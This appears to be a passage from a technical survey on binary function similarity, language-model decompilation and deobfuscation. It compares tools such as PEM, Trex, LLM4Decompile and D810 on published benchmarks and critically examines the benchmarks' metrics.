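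In-memory fuzzing (IMF) runs each function from its start and keeps mutating the inputs to reach more code. BLEX instead uses forced execution, which runs the function once, then repeatedly restarts at the first instruction not yet executed until it has covered them all. Each restart discards the values that earlier code computed, so BLEX may run an instruction in a state that could never occur in a normal run.

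PEM also forces execution down new paths, but keeps the values computed so far:

1. It gives every input the same value, such as 173, so the order of the parameters does not matter.
2. It runs the function and records memory accesses, the values read and written, and the outcomes of comparisons.
3. It picks a comparison, reverses its outcome and runs the function again, up to 400 times.
4. When the program uses an invalid address, PEM supplies a value from a random table, so the same address gives the same value in both functions.
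5. It compares the collections of recorded values.

The third step works only if PEM reverses corresponding comparisons in both versions. It therefore favours comparisons with the smallest or largest gap between their two values (the gap between 173 and 32 is 141).

Compilers add and remove comparisons, which changes the middle of this ranking more than the ends. Suppose a compiler leaves each comparison alone with probability 0.8, removes it with probability 0.1, and inserts another just before it with probability 0.1. The comparison with the smallest gap then keeps its rank with probability 0.8, the second with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and the third with probability 0.8 × (0.8² + 2 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.53. The 2 × 0.1² term is the probability that an insertion and a removal earlier in the ranking cancel out.

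The next table gives Recall@1 on Coreutils, where the pool contained only functions from the same program:

| Pair | IMF | BLEX | PEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC O2 and GCC O3 | 0.895 | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| GCC O0 and GCC O3 | 0.704 | 0.611 | 0.963 |
| Clang O0 and GCC O3 | 0.601 | – | 0.945 |

The scores for IMF and BLEX come from their own papers, so the setups may differ slightly. A separate test on 80 complex functions gives clearer evidence for PEM's sampling. Always choosing the most extreme comparison gave a Recall@1 of 0.79, while choosing at random with a preference for the extremes gave 0.91. Both strategies covered about 97% of the code at O0 and 93% at O3, so coverage alone doesn't make traces comparable.

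PEM fully or almost fully covered 90% of functions at O0 and 85% at O3. Functions with many inlined callees were the hardest. On Coreutils, its Recall@1 was 0.85 between 64-bit Intel and ARM code, compared with 0.89 within Intel code. Adding ARM support took half a day.

### Learning from short traces

*Trex* (Pei, Xuan and colleagues, 2020) uses execution only during pretraining. It runs each training function three times in an emulator with random register and memory values, for at most 30 seconds each time. The emulator skips jumps and calls that lead outside the function. *Trex* then hides some of the instructions and values and trains the model to predict them. For example, if `eax` holds 5 before `shl eax, 3` and its value at the next use is hidden, the model should predict 40.

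The random starting state makes many of these runs unrealistic, but each instruction still has its normal effect. After pretraining, the developers fine-tune Trex on function pairs without traces. Trex does not run the functions it compares.

Trex's AUC was at least 0.99 when only the processor, optimization level or obfuscation changed, and 0.96 when all three did. Skipping pretraining lowered AUC by 15.7%. Pretraining without the values recorded in execution traces lowered it by 7.2%, so the traces account for a little under half of the benefit of pretraining.

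These scores overstate how well Trex searches unfamiliar programs, because the fine-tuning and test functions came from the same project. When He and colleagues trained and tested Trex on separate projects, its Recall@1 across optimization levels was 0.47 in a pool of 100 candidates. With all settings mixed and a pool of 10,000, it was 0.09, compared with 0.44 for HermesSim.

### Comparing formulas

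Symbolic execution (section 7) produces a formula for a function's result instead of sample outputs. For the two functions above, the formulas are *x* × 8 and *x* << 3, and a solver can prove that they agree for every 32-bit input. This is impractical for larger functions because each branch can double the number of paths.

*sem2vec* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divides a function into short stretches of execution and derives formulas for each. A language model turns the formulas into embeddings, and a graph network combines them. A solver removes branches that can never run, but the final comparison uses embeddings, so a high score does not prove that two functions are equivalent. sem2vec also rounds constants to powers of two, so it treats 9 and 10 as identical.

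BinaryAI uses the same kind of graph network but takes instructions as input, so comparing the two shows what the formulas add. This table gives Recall@1 on OpenSSL, which was not in the training data. Each search compared GCC code at O0 with the code in the first column.

| Compared with | sem2vec | BinaryAI |
|---|---|---|
| GCC O3 | 0.619 | 0.625 |
| Clang O3 | 0.541 | 0.544 |
| OLLVM, instruction substitution | 0.501 | 0.521 |
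| OLLVM, bogus control flow | 0.497 | 0.269 |
| OLLVM, flattening | 0.310 | 0.240 |
| OLLVM, all three | 0.238 | 0.086 |

The formulas made almost no difference on ordinary code but nearly doubled the score under bogus control flow, where the solver can discard the false branches. Flattening still lowered the score a lot. The comparison is slightly uneven because the team used a different rule for each tool to exclude small functions.

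Symbolic execution also has gaps. sem2vec stops following a path if angr cannot resolve an indirect jump, and if angr has no model of a library function, it treats the call's result as unknown. *SemDiff*, by Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), limits symbolic execution to selected key instructions.

### What each method costs

The table compares the computing time, using the 3.7 million firmware functions from section 1 as an example:

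| Method | Code examined | Seconds per 1,000 functions | Time for 3.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| HermesSim | all recovered code | 28 | 29 hours |
| Trex | all recovered code | 116 | 5 days |
| PEM | sampled paths | about 330 | 14 days |
| sem2vec | blocks reachable through resolved jumps | 77,000 to 121,000 | 9 to 14 processor-years |

Fan and colleagues measured the first two rates on a graphics processor, and the others come from the tools' developers. Rates also depend on the dataset. HermesSim took 8,646 seconds for the 309,524 test functions in EXHIB's standard set but 13,580 seconds for the 1,251 in its semantic set. Much of the time must therefore depend on something besides the number of functions, so a rate from a small test is a poor basis for planning. For HermesSim, He and colleagues measured only about 3.6 seconds per 1,000 functions.

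PEM took 13 minutes to cover more than 95% of the code in Coreutils, while BLEX took 1.2 hours. PEM took 40 minutes to fully compare two Coreutils builds, and IMF took 32. PEM's searches are also slower because it does not reduce each function to a short embedding. At its usual rate of 2,000 comparisons per second, matching 54 queries against the firmware pool would take another 28 hours.

### Do these models capture meaning?

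HermesSim's AUC fell to 0.70 on EXHIB's independently written programs (section 2), although HermesSim describes its graph as "semantics-complete". The graph represents the operations of one implementation rather than the problem the programmer was solving.

Fan and colleagues attribute Trex's better result to its traces. This is doubtful, because Trex does not run the functions it compares, and SAFE and Gemini had slightly higher AUCs without traces. Solutions to the same problem read the same number of inputs and often print similar results, so models may match them by these features.

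Running the code might not solve the problem. PEM records comparisons and memory accesses as well as results, so it would probably find large differences between the two train programs from section 2.

The low score is weak evidence about performance on recompiled code, because a compiler normally keeps the programmer's algorithm. The Kelpie attack in section 8 is better evidence that HermesSim does not fully capture behaviour, since it misled the model without changing what the functions did.

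### Choosing a method

A lifted graph model such as HermesSim is a good first choice for ordinary changes of compiler, optimization level or processor. It is accurate and fast enough for millions of functions. If most failures involve inlining, expanding and re-optimizing callers is worth testing before changing models.

Adding training data is the better choice when the developer can obtain the compiler or obfuscator that causes the failures. Queries take no longer, but the developer must retrain the model and embed the whole pool again. For an unfamiliar obfuscator, sem2vec's results suggest that symbolic execution can help against branches that never run. All of these methods still require packed programs to be unpacked first, and virtualized code needs separate treatment (section 7).

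An analyst with a limited budget can still use the slower methods if a fast model narrows the search first. Keeping HermesSim's top 50 results for each of 54 queries leaves at most 2,700 functions. PEM could process these in about 15 minutes, and sem2vec in two to three hours on 30 processor threads. For the firmware example, the analyst would first have to add support for 32-bit ARM and MIPS.

The second stage can only reorder the candidates it receives. HermesSim's first 50 results contained 78.5% of the true matches in that firmware, so even a perfect second stage would miss the other 21.5%. The analyst should therefore measure the first model's recall at the planned cutoff before adding a slower second one.

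## Checking language models that read or decompile binaries

A language model's output is harder to check than a similarity model's score, which a tester can compare with a known answer. The language model returns code or prose, and many different outputs can be correct. Wrong answers are also harder to notice because they read as fluently as right ones.

Some language models are trained specifically to decompile code. The best known is LLM4Decompile, from 2024, a code model fine-tuned on compiled functions paired with their source. One version takes assembly as input, and another takes pseudocode, the C-like output of a rule-based decompiler such as Ghidra. Users can also give assembly or pseudocode to a general language model, such as Claude or GPT, and ask for C code, a function name, a summary or a list of bugs.

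### How wrong code passes the tests

Researchers usually check decompiled code by compiling it and running it on a few inputs with known outputs. Some also compare it with the original function on many generated inputs. Suppose a model decompiles `cap` from section 1 like this:

```c
int cap(int value, int limit) {
    return (value - limit > 0) ? limit : value;
}
```

This compiles, but that doesn't show it is correct, since a function that always returns zero would compile too. It would also pass a typical set of tests, because it gives the right answer for small numbers. But if `value` is −2,000,000,000 and `limit` is 2,000,000,000, the difference does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. In an unoptimized build it normally wraps around to 294,967,296, and the function returns `limit` instead of `value`.

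About a quarter of all possible input pairs cause such an overflow, so random testing over the full range would soon find the error. But it could easily miss an error that occurs for only one value of `limit`.

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) gives a real example, `decode6`, a function that converts an index into a position on a grid divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. Its ten published tests never reach the last band. LLM4Decompile and a newer model, SK2Decompile, both produced versions that passed all ten tests but matched the original on only 66 and 70 of 100 generated inputs, respectively. SK2Decompile used one variable for both the fixed width of six and the variable width of the last band. LLM4Decompile rearranged a comparison so that it overflowed, as in the `cap` example.

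To find such errors, the team automatically generates a small program that calls the original function, then uses fuzzing, as in section 10, to collect inputs. It runs the decompiled version on the same inputs and compares return values, output buffers, global variables and crashes.

Across eight systems, 4.9% of the 12,133 outputs that passed every published test behaved differently on at least one generated input. The true share may be higher because the comparison ignores most heap memory and, for a set of vulnerable functions, the inputs reached only 74% of branches on average.

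Decompiled code can also compile but be impossible to call because the model got a function's parameters wrong. Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?*, therefore count functions that compile together with the code that calls them. When a general model decompiled C++ and Rust programs back into their original languages, between 80% and 88% of the outputs compiled on their own but not with the calling code.

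### More code compiles, but less of it is correct

Liu and colleagues also tested systems on 291 library functions from GitHub that had no published tests. The systems included GLM-5.2, a general model from 2026, and DeGPT, which uses a general model (here Qwen3.6-35B, also from 2026) to make limited edits to pseudocode.

| System | Input | Compiles | Matches on every input | Behaves differently |
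|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | machine code | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| Hex-Rays | machine code | 81% | 78% | 3% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra pseudocode | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays pseudocode | 41% | 32% | 9% |
| DeGPT | Ghidra pseudocode | 74% | 69% | 5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays pseudocode | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| GLM-5.2 | assembly | 41% | 28% | 13% |

When LLM4Decompile rewrote Ghidra's output, more of it compiled but less of it was correct. When Ghidra cannot determine a type, it writes a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which often stops the code from compiling but shows the analyst what is missing. A language model replaces the placeholder with a guess, and if the code then compiles, the analyst cannot tell that the type was guessed.

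In the GitHub test, 53% of compiled functions with a newly introduced field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. This does not prove that the guesses caused the errors, because a model may guess more often on harder functions. Analysts can still use the pattern by first checking any name in the output that does not appear in the pseudocode.

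These errors can hide vulnerabilities from an analyst who tests only the decompiled code. The team decompiled 287 functions with published flaws and ran the results on inputs known to crash the originals. Of LLM4Decompile's 183 functions that compiled, 25 no longer crashed. The same happened with 11 of the 66 functions that GLM-5.2 produced from assembly, but with none of Ghidra's.

Yoda, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* that passing tests is not enough, and they also score how well the code preserves control flow and data structures. Among 19,625 outputs for router programs, those that recompiled had much higher overall scores. Part of that difference arises because the formula sets one component of the behaviour score to zero when recompilation fails. The rest of the behaviour score is based on patterns in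 the text and doesn't involve running the code, so it cannot replace a comparison like Liu's.

### The effect of optimization

LLM4Decompile's accuracy drops at high optimization levels. *Decoupling is a Necessity* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by using each decompiled function to search for its original among 10,853 source functions. The original ranked first in 69% of searches at O1, 66% at O2 and 51% at O3.

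Kohli and colleagues, in October 2026, ran the broadest comparison. They compiled 500 C functions for nine processor targets at five optimization levels, with and without symbols, which gave 45,000 binaries. The share of outputs that passed their tests fell at every step from O0 to O3. Os was similar to O2. The table gives averages over all the binaries:

| Method | Input | Compiles and can be called | Passes tests |
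|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | pseudocode | 64% | 58% |
| FidelityGPT | pseudocode | 47% | 35% |
| SK2Decompile | pseudocode | 53% | 33% |
| LLM4Decompile | pseudocode | 42% | 26% |
| DeGPT | pseudocode | 30% | 25% |
| LLM4Decompile | assembly | 14% | 5% |

Agent4Decompile, FidelityGPT and DeGPT used the same general model, Gemma 4 31B (2026), so the differences come from how each method uses it. FidelityGPT has the model find and correct distortions in pseudocode. Agent4Decompile repeatedly repairs its output using feedback that the other methods do not receive, namely compiler errors and the results of running the code.

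In a smaller test on 50 functions at O0 and O2, giving Gemma 4 a single round of compiler errors raised its pass rate from 47% to 59%.

Pseudocode also makes a model less dependent on the processor. The assembly version of LLM4Decompile, trained on 64-bit Intel and AMD code, passed 22% of tests on that code and none on 32-bit code. The pseudocode version passed 32% on the 64-bit code and 33% on the 32-bit code. All the methods did worse on the compact ARM instruction set common in microcontrollers, where Agent4Decompile passed 41%.

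Pass rates from different studies are not comparable, even when the functions come from the same collection. Kohli and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used ExeBench, a set of C functions from GitHub with tests. LLM4Decompile's pseudocode version had a 61% pass rate on the functions Liu's team used, but Kohli's team chose functions to cover the full range of difficulty, which probably made its sample harder.

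### ReSource and obfuscated code

Zhou and colleagues' own system, ReSource (August 2026), uses a general model from DeepSeek to rewrite pseudocode in three stages:

1. It looks up similar distorted lines in a database and adds hints about what the source code probably did.
2. A small trained model predicts an outline of the function's loops and branches.
3. The general model rewrites the function using the hints and the outline, and chooses readable names.

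The next table gives the share of searches that ranked the original function first. DeGPT and FidelityGPT used DeepSeek-R1 (2025) here. The last row shows the general model given only ReSource's final prompt.

| System | O1 | O2 | O3 | Bogus control flow | Flattening | Block splitting | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | 69% | 66% | 51% | 38% | 27% | 44% | 62% |
| DeGPT | 57% | 52% | 41% | 53% | 30% | 57% | 61% |
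| FidelityGPT | 62% | 60% | 54% | 65% | 60% | 59% | 72% |
| ReSource | 70% | 64% | 66% | 68% | 62% | 76% | 73% |
| Final prompt only | 64% | 61% | 56% | 68% | 52% | 71% | 68% |

ReSource was the most stable system, especially at O3, but its average of 68% was no higher than the average with either the hints or the outline removed. On flattened code, it scored 62%, compared with 74% without the hints and 71% without the outline. Using both the hints and the outline raised the average only when the team counted more than the first result. When they counted the first three, the average was 80%, compared with 78% without the hints and 77% without the outline. When they counted the first five, using both raised the average from 81% to 83%.

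Zhou and colleagues did not run the recovered code. A function with one comparison reversed could still resemble its original more than any other function in the pool, so these scores measure whether the output is recognizable, not whether it is correct. They also trained the outline predictor on the same optimization levels and kinds of obfuscation that they tested, so the results do not support their description of ReSource as "transformation-agnostic".

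### Choosing among 100 candidates

*LLM4Decompile* reports that the share of outputs passing tests fell by more than 70% under control-flow flattening and bogus control flow, and considers its models unsuitable for obfuscated code. Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*. They argue that the model can often produce a correct function, but that the usual method of taking the most probable next token at each step misses it.

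Given the correct beginning of a function, the model predicted the next token correctly in 84.5% of positions, and the correct token was among its top five predictions in 95.6%. Names and keywords were the hardest to predict, partly because compilation discards much of the information about them.

The team then generated 100 candidates per function with varying amounts of randomness, removed those that did not compile, and chose one of the rest. They compared several ways of choosing:

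- **Likelihood** picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity, which is exp(−average log probability of its tokens). If every token had a probability of 0.8, the perplexity would be 1/0.8 = 1.25. At 0.5 it would be 2.
- **Execution** runs the candidates and uses their outputs to choose.
- **An oracle** picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. It gives the upper limit for any method of choosing.

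The main measure is pass@1, the share of inputs for which the chosen output compiles and passes its tests. For ordinary code, the team left out every input for which none of the 100 candidates compiled. The table gives the published rate, then the rate over all inputs with those cases counted as failures. HumanEval-Decompile contains 164 short functions at four optimization levels.

| Test set and input | Inputs kept | Random choice | Likelihood | Execution | Oracle |
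|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Decompile, pseudocode | 634 of 656 | 68.2% → 65.9% | 73.3% → 70.8% | 70.8% → 68.4% | 92.7% → 89.6% |
| HumanEval-Decompile, assembly | 640 of 656 | 47.0% → 45.9% | 55.0% → 53.7% | 51.8% → 50.5% | 80.4% → 78.4% |
| ExeBench, pseudocode | 774 of 1,000 | 69.5% → 53.8% | 70.4% → 54.5% | 86.3% → 66.8% | 86.8% → 67.2% |
| ExeBench, assembly | 428 of 1,000 | 59.4% → 25.4% | 65.1% → 27.9% | 75.4% → 32.3% | 75.7% → 32.4% |

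The correction changes the results for the short functions only slightly, but with assembly as input it lowers the published ExeBench result from 75.4% to 32.3%. Better selection could hardly raise the corrected figure, because the model produced no compilable candidate for more than half of the inputs. On HumanEval-Decompile, the previous best result was SK2Decompile's 69.0%. If that figure covers all inputs, the correction reduces the team's claimed lead from 4.3 percentage points to 1.8.

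**Obfuscated code.** The team next built a dataset of 362,647 functions obfuscated with OLLVM and fine-tuned the pseudocode version of LLM4Decompile on the training part for one pass. It kept whole projects on one side of the training split. The table gives pass@1 with selection by execution on 1,000 test functions:

| Group | Functions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
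| O0 | 219 | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| O1 | 262 | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| O2 | 235 | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| O3 | 284 | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| Bogus control flow | 233 | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Flattening | 208 | 78.8% | 86.1% |
| Flattening and block splitting | 251 | 77.7% | 90.8% |
| Instruction substitution | 308 | 83.1% | 87.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 79.5% | 88.8% |

Fine-tuning helped in every group and reduced the gap between O0 and O3 from 8.8 to about 4 points. With selection by likelihood, which needs no tests, the overall rate rose from 58.1% to 77.1%.

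These rates probably need no correction for excluded inputs. The groups add up to all 1,000 functions, and the share that compiled was the same for both selection methods (88.0% before fine-tuning, 94.7% after). Both results would be expected if functions without a compilable candidate counted as failures.

However, the results do not show how much obfuscation lowers the model's pass rate. Before fine-tuning, the model passed 79.5% of obfuscated functions but only 66.8% of ordinary ExeBench functions, counting all inputs. Obfuscation is unlikely to make decompilation easier, so the two samples must differ in difficulty. This may be because the obfuscated set contains only functions that the team could combine with their dependencies into a file that compiles. A controlled test would compare the model's results on ordinary and obfuscated builds of the same functions.

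The training and test data also came from the same obfuscator. A similarity model trained on OLLVM transferred poorly to Tigress (Section 9), so a decompiler needs the same test before anyone relies on it for unfamiliar obfuscation.

The team also tried the pipeline on a routine from the Mirai botnet that decrypts its hidden strings, compiled normally at O2. The fine-tuned model's output was closest to the source, scoring 27.0 on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity between pieces of code. The original model scored 20.1 and Ghidra 11.3. This example is evidence that the output is more readable, but it doesn't show that the code behaves correctly.

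### What selection by execution needs

An analyst who chooses among candidates by running them needs inputs for the function, the original's outputs for those inputs, and a program that calls each candidate correctly. Benchmarks supply all three, but Mächtle and colleagues acknowledge that they are rarely available in real reverse engineering.

An analyst can sometimes obtain the outputs by running the original function in an emulator, but must first work out its parameters, prepare any memory it reads and supply the functions it calls. This may be worthwhile for a decryption routine but not for every function in a large program. Generating the candidates is quick by comparison, at about 12.6 seconds per function.

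Selecting candidates by execution can also hide errors. On ExeBench, this method came within half a point of the oracle, which has access to the scoring tests. A candidate that passes a narrow set of tests can still fail on other inputs, as `decode6` did. A fair evaluation should therefore choose candidates with one set of inputs and score them with another.

### Names and summaries from general models

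Optimization has less effect on function naming than average scores suggest. *REFORGE*, the naming benchmark from section 3, tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3) and four from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1). The models received Ghidra pseudocode from 15 small C programs written for the test.

When *REFORGE* compared scores on the same functions at O0 and O3, the average changed by at most 0.033 for any model, and statistical tests showed no reliable drop. The ordinary averages fell more, mostly because the set of functions changed as it shrank from 220 to 132.

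Scores were low at every level, with an average F1 between 0.18 and 0.29 for words shared with the original name and at most 7.1% of names matching exactly. The F1 measure is strict, because `matrix_multiplication` gets no credit for a function called `mat_multiply`. By a second measure based on meaning, about one in seven of the names that scored zero were reasonable.

Variable names seem to suffer more. Won, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REBench*, tested seven open models with 13 to 15 billion parameters: CodeLlama, Llama 2 and WizardCoder from 2023, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024, and Qwen 3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. On 64-bit Intel and AMD code, five of them had an F1 above 0.1 at O0 but only about 0.05 at O1 to O3. (CodeLlama and Llama 2 were weaker from the start.)

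Optimization plausibly makes this task harder, because it removes variables and merges their uses. But the number of variables in the dataset also fell from 3.65 million at O0 to 1.65 million at O1, so the averages cover different sets of variables. Separating the added difficulty from the change in variables would require a paired comparison like the one in *REFORGE*.

Summaries are harder to score because one function can have many correct descriptions. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026) notes that measures based on shared phrases penalize reasonable rewording. They can also give a high score to a wrong summary that differs from a correct one by a single word, such as "encrypts" for "decrypts". To test whether summaries stay accurate when code is optimized, an evaluator could write factual questions about each function and check whether its summary at each optimization level answers them correctly.

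### Finding bugs and backdoors

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, gave general models a more practical task. They planted backdoors in network software, such as web and DNS servers, and let the models examine the compiled programs with Ghidra and other tools. A model passed if it identified the backdoor and gave its location. The leading results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, come from models released between late 2025 and early 2026:

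| Model | Released | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | early 2026 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort setting | December 2025 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 44% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) found 26%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) found 21%. The effort setting mattered as much as the choice of model, since GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9% without the highest setting.

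False alarm rates also differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrongly reported a backdoor in 17% of tests on clean programs, while GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting reported none.

The benchmark provides little evidence about obfuscation. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* lists one task labelled "obfuscated", which Claude Opus 4.6 solved in every run, but each task had only about three runs. Section 12 covers the separate question of whether models can remove obfuscation, which *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) examines.

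Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores may understate what is possible now. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed-source software and find ways to exploit it. According to the security vendor Penligent, Anthropic had the model reconstruct plausible source code from a stripped program, then gave it both that code and the original binary to search for flaws. With the binary, the model can check a suspected bug against the real program, which guards against the invented code that Liu and colleagues found.

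To measure a model's robustness, a tester could plant a flaw in a program, build the program at O0, O2 and O3 and with an obfuscator, and build a version without the flaw in the same ways. The tester should keep the model, tools, effort setting and time limit the same and run the model several times on each build. The tester should then reproduce each reported flaw on the original binary, because a crash in decompiled code may come from an error the decompiler introduced.

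## Removing obfuscation with language models

A decompiler that works perfectly on an obfuscated program still returns the dispatcher loops, false branches and padded arithmetic that section 6 described. Deobfuscation removes them, so that an analyst can read the function or pass a cleaner version to another tool. The work has four steps:

1. **Identify the transformation.** A loop around a large `switch` suggests flattening. Branches that test global variables nobody changes suggest opaque predicates. Long mixtures of arithmetic and bitwise operators suggest mixed Boolean-arithmetic.
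2. **Choose a tool.** Rule-based tools handle the patterns their developers anticipated. Language models accept any code, but their output comes with no guarantee.
3. **Simplify.** It helps to remove one layer at a time and keep every intermediate version.
4. **Check the behaviour.** The analyst runs the original and the simplified code on the same inputs, or has a solver prove that two short expressions are equal.

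### How D810 and GooMBA work

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* describes D810 and GooMBA, rule-based tools that run inside the Hex-Rays decompiler. They edit its microcode, the intermediate representation from which it generates pseudocode.

D810 targets flattening, bogus control flow and instruction substitution. It traces variables backwards, simulates parts of the execution and matches known patterns. In the flattened `magnitude` function from section 6, the variable `next` holds the number of the next block. Block B sets `next` to 2. Simulating the dispatcher with that value leads to block C, so the tool can connect B directly to C. Block A sets `next` to 1 or 2, depending on the sign of the input, so it gets one edge to B and one to C. These changes make the dispatcher unnecessary and restore the original three blocks and three edges.

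GooMBA simplifies mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions. It walks through an expression, applies algebraic rules to find a shorter candidate, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the two are always equal. If the solver proves they are, GooMBA makes the replacement. For example, it can replace (*a* XOR *b*) + 2(*a* AND *b*) with *a* + *b*.

That proof covers one expression for all its inputs, but not earlier mistakes, such as a block that the disassembler missed. The paper describes no such proof for D810, so an analyst should test its output. When no rule applies, both tools leave the code unchanged, which at least makes the failure easy to see.

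### BinDeobfBench and its four metrics

The same paper, from April 2026, introduces BinDeobfBench, the broadest comparison of language models on this task. It starts from 2,092 C and C++ solutions to programming problems and applies six transformations:

- bogus control flow, instruction substitution and flattening, from OLLVM
- opaque predicates and mixed Boolean-arithmetic, from Tigress
- immediate moves, from the binary obfuscator Alcatraz, which split a simple assignment into several steps

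Six transformations give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations. Across four processor types and four optimization levels, these produce 2,108,736 variants, from which the team sampled 500 functions per configuration. The team gave the decompiled pseudocode to nine language models, all released by mid-2025, and prompted them for a clean version.

The team scored the results in four ways, none of which runs the code:

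- **Lexical consistency** is the overlap in short token sequences with the pseudocode of the unobfuscated program (the BLEU score).
- **Semantic preservation** is 0.55 times the similarity of two embeddings plus 0.45 times the overlap in parameters, global variables, calls and return values.
- **Simplicity** is based on the entropy of the tokens, with lower values counted as better.
- **Readability** is Halstead effort, which grows with the number and variety of operators and operands.

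The second metric measures resemblance rather than behaviour. Flattening doesn't change what a function does, so flattened code would score 100% on a measure of behaviour before any repair, but it scores 68% on this metric. The score of 72% after repair is therefore a gain of four points in resemblance, and is only weak evidence that the repair is correct. If a model reverses one comparison, the parameters, calls and return values can all stay the same, so nearly half of the score would not change.

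On mixed Boolean-arithmetic, GooMBA's output scored 64% for semantic preservation, nine percentage points below the untouched code, even though a solver checks its rewrites.

The entropy metric has a different flaw. It adds up the change in entropy that each token causes, and all the intermediate terms cancel:

(*H*₁ − *H*₀) + (*H*₂ − *H*₁) + … + (*H*ₙ − *H*ₙ₋₁) = *H*ₙ − *H*₀.

The remaining metric, the entropy of the whole function, averages 5.61 for unobfuscated code and 5.36 for flattened code. Flattened code scores lower because flattening adds repetitive text. By this metric it is already simpler than the original, so a further decrease is not an improvement.

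### What the models recovered

The table gives lexical consistency, then semantic preservation, for unoptimized 64-bit Intel and AMD code. The third column shows whichever of the nine models had the best lexical score. ChatDEOB is a language model fine-tuned for deobfuscation.

| Transformation | Untouched | Best of nine models | ChatDEOB | Rule-based tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus control flow | 33% / 71% | 51% / 69% (DeepSeek-R1) | 64% / 72% | 60% / 70% (D810) |
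| Substitution | 87% / 86% | 88% / 88% (Qwen3) | 89% / 83% | 93% / 84% (D810) |
| Flattening | 27% / 68% | 46% / 72% (DeepSeek-R1) | 49% / 74% | 83% / 75% (D810) |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | 45% / 74% | 53% / 76% (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 61% / 75% | 43% / 64% (GooMBA) |
| Opaque predicates | 35% / 70% | 36% / 68% (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 58% / 80% | – |
| Immediate moves | 63% / 61% | 63% / 61% (ReCopilot) | 74% / 85% | – |

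D810's lead on flattening is the clearest result, although the metric is biased towards it. The metric uses decompiler output as the reference, and D810 works inside the decompiler, so its variable names and layout match automatically. A language model that picks better names loses points. When the team left symbols in the binaries, DeepSeek-R1's lexical score fell from 48% to 31%, because the model tried to predict the real names and usually chose different ones. Still, differences in names and layout are unlikely to explain D810's 34-point lead.

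ChatDEOB had the best lexical score of any language model on all six transformations, with only seven billion parameters. The original ChatDEOB was built on GPT-3.5, but the benchmark team re-created it on Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained it on separate code from the same corpus as the test, so its scores do not measure performance on unfamiliar obfuscators. ReCopilot, which has the same base model but was trained on other binary analysis tasks, stayed within 0.6 points of the untouched code's lexical score on each transformation.

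With all six transformations combined, semantic preservation was 63% for DeepSeek-R1, 58% for ChatDEOB and 55% for ReCopilot. With one transformation, ChatDEOB had the highest score, at 78%. The team left out D810 and GooMBA because neither could process the combinations.

Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly changed the style of the output. With five examples, CodeLlama's lexical score rose from 44% to 66%, but its semantic score reached only 72.9%, compared with 71.7% for untouched code. DeepSeek-R1's semantic score stayed below that of the untouched code however many examples it was given.

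The team also recompiled and obfuscated malware from published source code and tested 500 functions. DeepSeek-R1 reduced Halstead effort by about 60%, and ChatDEOB had the highest semantic score. The rule-based tools performed poorly on obfuscation that the malware writers had added by hand. Halstead effort also falls when a model deletes necessary code, so the 60% reduction does not measure correct repair.

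### Raw assembly

Sometimes the decompiler fails and the analyst has only assembly. Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025), in *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, gave eight commercial models the assembly of one C function obfuscated with OLLVM. The function picks one of four formulas according to the remainder of its input divided by four. For a remainder of zero, it returns

(*n* OR 0xBAAAD0BF) × (2 XOR *n*).

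The team rated how much help each model needed, from 0 (none) to 5 (the answer could not be corrected). A dash means that the model produced no useful output or, in the last column, that the team left out a weaker model.

| Model | Bogus control flow | Substitution | Flattening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1–2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
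| o1 pro | 3 | – | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 5 | 1–2 | 5 |
| o3-mini | 4–5 | – | – | – |
| Grok 2 | – | – | 1–2 | – |

Flattening was the easiest obfuscation for most models, although the paper's summary ranks bogus control flow as less resistant. One reason may be that flattening leaves each formula intact inside its block, and this function has only four. Substitution breaks up the formulas. In BinDeobfBench, substituted code was already 87% similar to the original before any repair, so substitution may be a much smaller obstacle for someone who has working pseudocode.

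The typical error with bogus control flow was an invented loop. DeepSeek R1 found the four formulas but repeated them ten times, apparently because a false branch compared a variable with 10. With all three transformations, it produced constants such as 0xDEADBEEF, a well-known programmers' placeholder that appears nowhere in the assembly.

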